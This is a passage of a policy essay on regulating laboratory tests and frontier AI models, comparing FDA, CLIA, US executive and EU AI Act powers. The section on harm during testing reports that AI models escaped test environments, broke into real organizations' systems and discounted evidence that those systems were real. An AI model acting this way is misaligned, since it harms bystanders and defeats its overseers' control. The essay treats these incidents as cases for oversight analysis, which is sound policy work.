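On May 19, 2026, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced the Enhancing CLIA Act. It would write Jordan's conclusion into law by stating that laboratory-developed tests are not devices, but it would also give CMS much more to do. Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act* (2026) summarizes the bill, which differs from the FDA's rule in several ways:

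| | FDA rule of 2024 | Bill of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | FDA | CMS |
| Review before use | Phased in for many new tests | Optional |
| Tests already in use | Exempt from much of the rule | Must meet the new standard after two years |
| List of tests | Registration and listing with the FDA | Central CMS database |
| Harmful errors | Reports under the device rules | Deaths within five days, most other serious harm every quarter |

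The *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would formally close the gap that the FDA complained about by requiring a "reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity" for every test that laboratories use on patients. But the bill lists peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines, bench studies, case histories and several other kinds of acceptable evidence, and one kind may be enough. A laboratory might therefore meet the standard with a few case histories, whereas Philips had to run a trial of 2,000 cases.

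CMS could order a laboratory to stop offering a test that did not meet the standard, but it would first need credible and verifiable information that something was wrong. A laboratory could also pay an approved outside reviewer to confirm that its test met the standard. CMS could not then challenge the test for the uses the reviewer had confirmed, which gives laboratories a reason to seek review voluntarily. A careless reviewer could therefore shield a bad test, although CMS could withdraw the reviewer's approval.

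The bill would also treat the analysis of a patient's digital laboratory data, including scanned slides, as laboratory work, even if the software runs elsewhere. A laboratory could use material from other companies as long as it remained responsible for the test. This wording would apparently let a hospital laboratory build its own cancer-detecting program on another company's AI model and use it without FDA review. Paige had to go through FDA review to sell such a program, and a company that sold one to unrelated laboratories might still have to under the bill.

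There is a reasonable case for the difference, because a laboratory that builds a program for itself can test it on its own scanner and patients, and only those patients are at risk if it fails. But the bill would let a laboratory share its test with every other qualified laboratory with the same parent company, so a faulty test at a national chain could put millions of patients at risk.

The bill went to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

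### What CMS is asking

On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked the public how to update the CLIA regulations, many of which have hardly changed since 1992 (Epstein Becker Green, *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*, 2026). The agencies asked how laboratories establish the performance of their own tests, how they use AI to interpret results, and how they check that the software works.

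They also asked about "data-only" facilities, which analyze laboratory data but never handle specimens. Under current CMS guidance, these facilities generally don't need a CLIA certificate. A company that analyzed scans for hospitals could therefore argue that it is outside CLIA because it handles no specimens, and outside the FDA's authority because it provides a service. That argument would be plausible, though the FDA would probably answer that the company's software is a device.

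Comments closed on September 14. ADLM (2026) recommended that AI tools in laboratories meet the same validation and monitoring standards as traditional tests. The Association for Molecular Pathology, which had just helped defeat the FDA's rule, asked CMS to require laboratories to establish the clinical validity of every test they develop. It offered a list of acceptable evidence much like the one in Dunn's bill.

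That request makes the laboratories' position more consistent than it might look. They objected to the FDA and its premarket review, and the association says its members already confirm clinical validity as good practice. But under both the association's proposal and the bill, a laboratory would largely judge its own evidence.

CMS has not proposed new rules, and it might loosen the existing ones. Sundling reports that the American Society for Clinical Pathology expects a deregulatory proposal, and warns that weaker rules could lead to more errors and delays in treatment. Epstein Becker Green thinks formal rulemaking is possible within one to three years.

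### What the FDA lost by waiting

The FDA had sensible reasons for leaving laboratories alone in 1976. The tests were simple, few people depended on any one of them, and the agency had thousands of other devices to classify. If it had enforced the rules strictly, hospitals might have lost tests that nobody else would make. The policy also let laboratories develop genetic tests quickly.

But the longer the FDA waited to use its power, the harder it became to use. By 2024 laboratories offered about 79,000 tests built on the assumption that the FDA would not interfere. The agency could not review them all, so it had to exempt most of them from much of its rule, which left many of the tests that had worried it on the market. The number of tests also made the FDA's claim of authority less plausible in court, because the claim implied that laboratories had been breaking the law on a huge scale.

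The FDA's appeals to Congress may have hurt it too. It paused its plan in 2017 to let legislators find a solution, and when they didn't, the laboratories cited the failed bills as evidence that Congress had never wanted the FDA to have this power. If an agency with doubtful authority asks for a clearer law and Congress refuses, its opponents will use the refusal against it, but if it doesn't ask, a judge may eventually rule that the old law isn't enough.

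The FDA might have lost its power over laboratory tests even if it had used it earlier, since the wording of the law would have been the same. But a formal rule in the 1990s would have gone to court while judges still deferred to agencies on unclear laws. If the FDA had lost anyway, Congress would have known decades ago that nobody was checking clinical validity.

The exemptions in the 2024 rule had a similar weakness, because they protected laboratories only as long as the FDA chose to keep them. A future administration could have withdrawn them as easily as the FDA's parent department changed its policy in 2020 and 2021. Laboratories and AI developers are no safer relying on unwritten limits to a regulator's powers than on the regulator's choice not to use them.

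CMS may already have the power to require that laboratory tests be clinically valid. The CLIA statute requires it to set standards that make laboratory work "valid and reliable", and the Association for Molecular Pathology argues that this wording allows CMS to require clinical validity. If so, CMS could have imposed this requirement at any time since 1988. But if it did so now, a laboratory could sue, arguing that CMS had not read the statute this way for almost forty years.

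## Approval and certification of the general-purpose model itself

No US statute explicitly gives a federal agency the power to approve a general-purpose AI model before release. Researchers have proposed such a power for years, often citing the FDA as an example. In June 2026, the US government began using a similar power without a new law.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's method. A regulator requires a company to run tests before a later step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Many rules either require tests or let an official refuse a product, but not both. The combination is stronger than either part, because an agency that needs the results for its decision can set requirements for how the company runs the tests. A company that hopes to launch new products for years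 also has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

### Four proposals from 2023 and 2024

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that frontier AI is ready for such a regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British paper that draws on interviews with 20 experts, had already recommended one. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, would apply the FDA's methods mainly to products. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a complete procedure for certifying models, based mostly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

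| Work | What the model's developer would have to do | Stage | A main objection it raises to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Announce large training runs, admit outside auditors and win a regulator's approval | Notice before training, approval before sale | The FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, and these models don't have one |
| AI Now Institute | At a minimum, document the model and its training data | Before products built on the model go on sale | It is unclear what counts as the AI market |
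| Carpenter and Ezell | Nothing definite yet; regulators would learn from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting | Perhaps before training, if a full regime follows | A catastrophe could happen while regulators are still learning |
| *Certified Safe* | Get permission to train, then pass an agreed set of experiments | From before training until after release | A company could use the model internally without permission |

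The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute disagree about whether a regulator can usefully judge a model apart from its products. The Ada Lovelace Institute concludes that the largest models are at least as complex as Class III medical devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It wants a regulator to approve the model itself because a single fault there can spread to everything that other companies build on it. Products in critical fields would need a second approval. The institute recommends funding the regulator on the scale of aviation or nuclear regulators, such as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which has more than 1,000 staff.

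The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach works best for a finished product, because an examiner can check whether it is safe and effective for a particular use. The institute sees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying that approach to the model itself, such as listing every possible harm in advance. It suggests borrowing instead from financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread from one bank to others. The institute also points out that AI policy has concentrated on harm and mostly neglected benefit. The FDA weighs both, and a regulator that approved a model without evidence of its benefits could not weigh them against its risks.

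Each institute seems right about a different kind of harm. Testing the bare model would reveal little about how well a hospital's chatbot explains a potassium result. But if a model can break into a hardened network, so can every product that contains it, unless a filter blocks that ability, so it makes sense to test for it once, in the model itself.

*Certified Safe* has the most detailed plan for such testing:

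1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies for a training authorization. It describes the model, predicts how the model's abilities will develop, and agrees on safety and security measures that the regulator verifies.
2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile the two sides write a "certification basis", a list of everything the model must satisfy, and the developer plans experiments for each item.
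3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the legal conditions for using it, and instructions for keeping it safe after release.

The FAA can write a list like this for an airliner because engineers know what an airliner has to survive. US rules require its structure to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds without failing. Nobody has a comparable figure for a language model. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem, and its five main challenges include writing a specific and complete list and designing reliable experiments for each item. It also concedes that a computation threshold may be a poor way to filter out safe models, and that the paperwork could slow American developers.

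Those challenges matter more than the order of the steps, because a regulator could set up the whole procedure within a few years and still have nothing sound to put on the list.

### Why drugs were easier to regulate

Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI lacks much of what makes approval regulation work for drugs and devices. A regulator has to know what the product is, who makes it, what could go wrong with it and whether the company has tested it.

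A regulator can combine results from thousands of patients who take a drug because they all take the same molecule. A general-purpose model changes whenever somebody retrains it on new data or connects it to new tools, and each change can alter the risk. This makes it hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new product and whether earlier evidence still applies to it.

Regulators also know where to look for a drug's dangers. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and specialists have spent decades learning how to measure the damage and what it leads to. A large trial will usually include enough cases to estimate the risk. There is no such record of catastrophes caused by AI, so testers can only look for those they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before the 2008 financial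 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

An AI developer can train or test a model without telling anyone, whereas a drug company can't easily hide a trial, because it needs the FDA's permission for the drug's investigational use, as well as hospitals and patients. The developer's cloud provider might notice the enormous amount of computation used in training, and Carpenter and Ezell see this as one of the more promising ways to detect unreported training.

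Even for drugs, regulators have trouble enforcing tests once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to follow-up studies. This supports requiring the most important tests before release, when the company still needs the regulator's approval.

None of this rules out approval regulation for AI, because the FDA didn't start out with these advantages either. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market, but companies didn't have to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug until 1938, or evidence of effectiveness until 1962. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's requirements helped create the science it now relies on, because companies had to pay for research to sell their drugs. Requiring approval for AI models might likewise help create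 the science needed to evaluate them.

But the history of drugs also shows that a slow start can do harm. According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 law followed the deaths of more than 100 people who had taken a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent. The medicine's maker had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance. Carpenter and Ezell accept that learning by experience is dangerous if society can't recover from the first serious accident.

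### Current American and European powers

Governments now have several ways to examine or restrict a frontier model. They differ in who does the testing, what the model or developer has to satisfy, and where the power comes from:

| Power | Who tests | Standard | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Federal agencies | A classified test of hacking ability | An executive order; developers take part voluntarily |
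| US export controls | No published testing requirement | None published | Export control law |
| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | Standards for internal controls, due January 31, 2027 | Voluntary commitments |
| EU AI Act | The developer, and the European Commission if it chooses | Duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks | Legislation |

None of these is approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. American officials have in practice decided when a model could go on sale, but without any public rule about tests. The EU has public rules about tests but doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

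The testing framework comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

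Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified test with the EU's public criteria. Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the test questions, and publishing a list of good hacking tasks might help criminals. But a developer can't check its own results against a secret threshold, whereas a company that wants to sell an A1c test can check its results against the FDA's published limit on errors before it applies. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the government treats two companies alike.

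The framework itself is also secret. In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that the government still had not released it and that it was unclear which models it covered. The order mentions only hacking, so a model could pass the test and still be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

### How export controls became a gate

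On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The public then lost access to both models, presumably because Anthropic had no quick and reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones. Access returned on July 1.

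On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its planned release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. This account comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote. It concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, because other developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. The center leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the scheme as involuntary preapproval in June.

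According to Conner, this contradicts the executive order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. The criticism is fair politically but weaker legally, because the order only limits what that section authorizes, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes mainly from a 2018 law. That law also exempts most of the department's export decisions from ordinary court review. Conner's better argument is that Congress has never explicitly told the executive branch to decide when AI companies may release their models.

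Defenders of the government can point out that it had to act quickly. Mythos had shown an unusual ability to hack, and Congress had created no procedure for dealing with it. Even Conner accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in this way.

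The main objection is to the lack of limits. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* criticizes the administration for governing by broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. By contrast, a company that the FDA turns down knows which rule it failed to satisfy. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from retaliation. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with public disclosure and a right to challenge them in court.

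### Auditors before standards

Developers signed the White House accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work without knowing exactly what to check.

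If the audits follow those standards, they will certify the developer more than the model, just as CLIA certifies laboratories rather than their test kits. That could still be useful, because an auditor might find that a company ignores its own test results, which testing the model wouldn't reveal. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may face no legal penalty.

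### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including the extra duties for models the Act classes as having systemic risk. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* lists developers' extra duties as evaluating these models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the models and their equipment from attack.

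According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can demand documents and commission independent tests, with access to source code if necessary, so it doesn't have to rely on the developer's own evaluation. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that in serious cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to answer.

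The European Commission says it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" and keep its formal powers in reserve. A dialogue is quicker and cheaper than a legal dispute, and the Commission probably needs the developers' technical help. But the developer can keep selling its model during the dialogue, so it has less reason to answer questions quickly than a company waiting for FDA approval, which earns nothing from its product until the agency approves it.

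### Harm during testing

All these powers focus on models that companies have released or plan to release. In the summer of 2026, however, AI models caused harm during tests. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) covered the EU's new powers only days after the first reports of this harm.

OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of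 recent cybersecurity incidents*, covered four incidents. The models' instructions had described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Requiring approval before release can't prevent this kind of accident. It could even make such accidents more common, because a regulator who wants to know whether a model can hack has to require somebody to test it. Drug regulation has a similar problem. A company can't show that a drug is safe for people without giving it to people, so the FDA regulates the trials too.

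Under 21 CFR Part 812, a company may use an uncleared medical device in a study if it meets certain conditions. If the device could seriously harm participants, as a new implant could, the company must apply to the FDA before the study starts. The study may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency approves it, unless the agency objects. An institutional review board, a committee that protects people in research, must also approve the study. For a less risky device, the board's approval is enough. The company must normally get participants' informed consent, and it may not promote the device as safe or effective for the purpose being studied.

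The company must also report any unexpected serious effect of the device to the FDA and the review boards within 10 working days. If it decides that the effect creates an unreasonable risk to participants, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days.

These rules apply only when a study has human participants. An engineer can test a scanner on a bench without the FDA's permission, because a fault there can't cause a misdiagnosis. Many diagnostic studies are also exempt, and Philips's trial would probably have qualified, since its patients had been diagnosed by microscope at least a year earlier. By the same logic, a test of a model's hacking ability would need no permission, because it has no human participants. But the organizations that the models broke into were bystanders, and nobody had asked for their consent.

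An equivalent for AI would therefore have to protect people outside the test. A developer could submit its plan for isolating, monitoring and shutting down the model, and an outside reviewer could check the network connection before the test started. That check might well have caught Anthropic's configuration mistake. *Certified Safe* comes closest to this, because its regulator would verify safety and security measures before training. The Ada Lovelace Institute would make developers report near misses, which could warn other companies before one of their models escaped.

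Reviewing every test would be a bad idea because developers run tests constantly, and a 30-day wait could discourage safety research more than reckless development. A compromise based on the FDA's two levels of risk could let developers run ordinary benchmarks freely but require a review before they give a powerful model hacking tools and a goal. Someone would still have to decide which models are powerful enough to need a review, preferably before running the test meant to measure how powerful they are.

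### The dispute over the research exemption

The European Commission is considering whether the AI Act already covers such accidents. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered weren't enough, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests partly concern whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. The Commission has only requested information so far, but formal investigations could start in December or January, Stanciuc reports.

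Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The companies' best defense is an exemption for research, testing and development before an AI system or model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but an unplanned escape doesn't fit it well, even though the models attacked real systems. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the term means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, to gather data and check that a system follows the law. The Act's definition also refers to testing a system for its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single intended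 purpose.

According to Stanciuc, the Commission might argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 of the Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. It would be odd for legislators to mention development if the exemption removed all development from the Act. The companies can reply that the exemption has no exception for risky models, and that "development" could refer to risks that start in development and appear after release.

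Whether the exemption applies may depend on whether the model was already on sale in Europe, because it covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. A company that was testing a model it already sold there has a much weaker claim to the exemption. If the model had never been on sale, the companies seem to have the stronger argument, though no court has ruled on it.

There is also a practical case for the exemption, since developers need to find out what a model can do before they sell it and may avoid difficult tests if every accident leads to a fine. They must still obey other laws, including those against breaking into computers. But the exemption fits AI research poorly. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post code or models online with their papers may become liable under the Act. A professor who shares a small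 model could have duties that a large company avoids while testing a far more dangerous one in private.

### Models that never go on sale

Some models may never reach a market. A developer can keep its strongest model for its own staff, who might use it to write software, look for security flaws or train the next model. The AI Now Institute asks whether a company that develops AI only for itself is part of the AI market, and notes that counting such companies would make Walmart an AI company.

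The US framework has this gap. A developer can ask the government to assess a model that is still under development, but the 30-day access period is tied to a planned release. In Europe, an explanatory passage in the AI Act generally exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The passage adds that the obligations for models with systemic risk should always apply. But such passages only help courts interpret the law, while the exemption for work done before release is in the law itself.

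Laboratory-developed tests were similarly not subject to FDA review, first because of the agency's policy and then because of the Texas decision. In both cases, an organization can build something powerful and use it itself without the review a seller would face.

A laboratory's in-house test differs from an internal AI model in who depends on the results. The laboratory uses its test on patients, so even a test used only in-house affects people outside the laboratory, and their doctors may notice if the results make no sense. The laboratory also needs a CLIA certificate, whether or not it sells anything. An internal AI model may have no patients or customers, in which case nobody outside the company is in a position to complain. And no American law like CLIA requires the company using the model to be certified.

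The possible harms also differ. A bad laboratory test mainly endangers the people who take it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unsuccessful drug usually sits on a shelf and threatens nobody, while thieves could copy an unreleased model and use it. A model can also cause trouble from inside the company, as the summer's incidents showed. Keeping a model off the market reduces some risks, such as misuse by customers, but does little about theft or trouble from inside the company.

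Financial incentives make the gap harder to close. A drug company can't profit from a drug it never sells, so the FDA's power to refuse approval is a strong threat. An AI developer, however, can profit from an unreleased model if it speeds up the company's own research. Strict approval requirements for sale could therefore lead the developer to keep using its most dangerous model internally and release a weaker one that passes easily.

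AI would be easier to oversee than laboratory tests in one respect. The FDA's 2024 rule would have covered more than a thousand laboratories, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator could plausibly keep inspectors at each one. To cover models that companies use internally, a law would have to apply from the start of a large training run, or from the first time employees use the model for real work.

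Inspectors would also need to know that the model exists. *Certified Safe* recommends better methods of tracking large amounts of computation and stronger protection for employees who report violations. Inspectors returned to Theranos only after a former employee complained. A model stored on a rented computer in another state would be easier to hide than Theranos's room full of machines.
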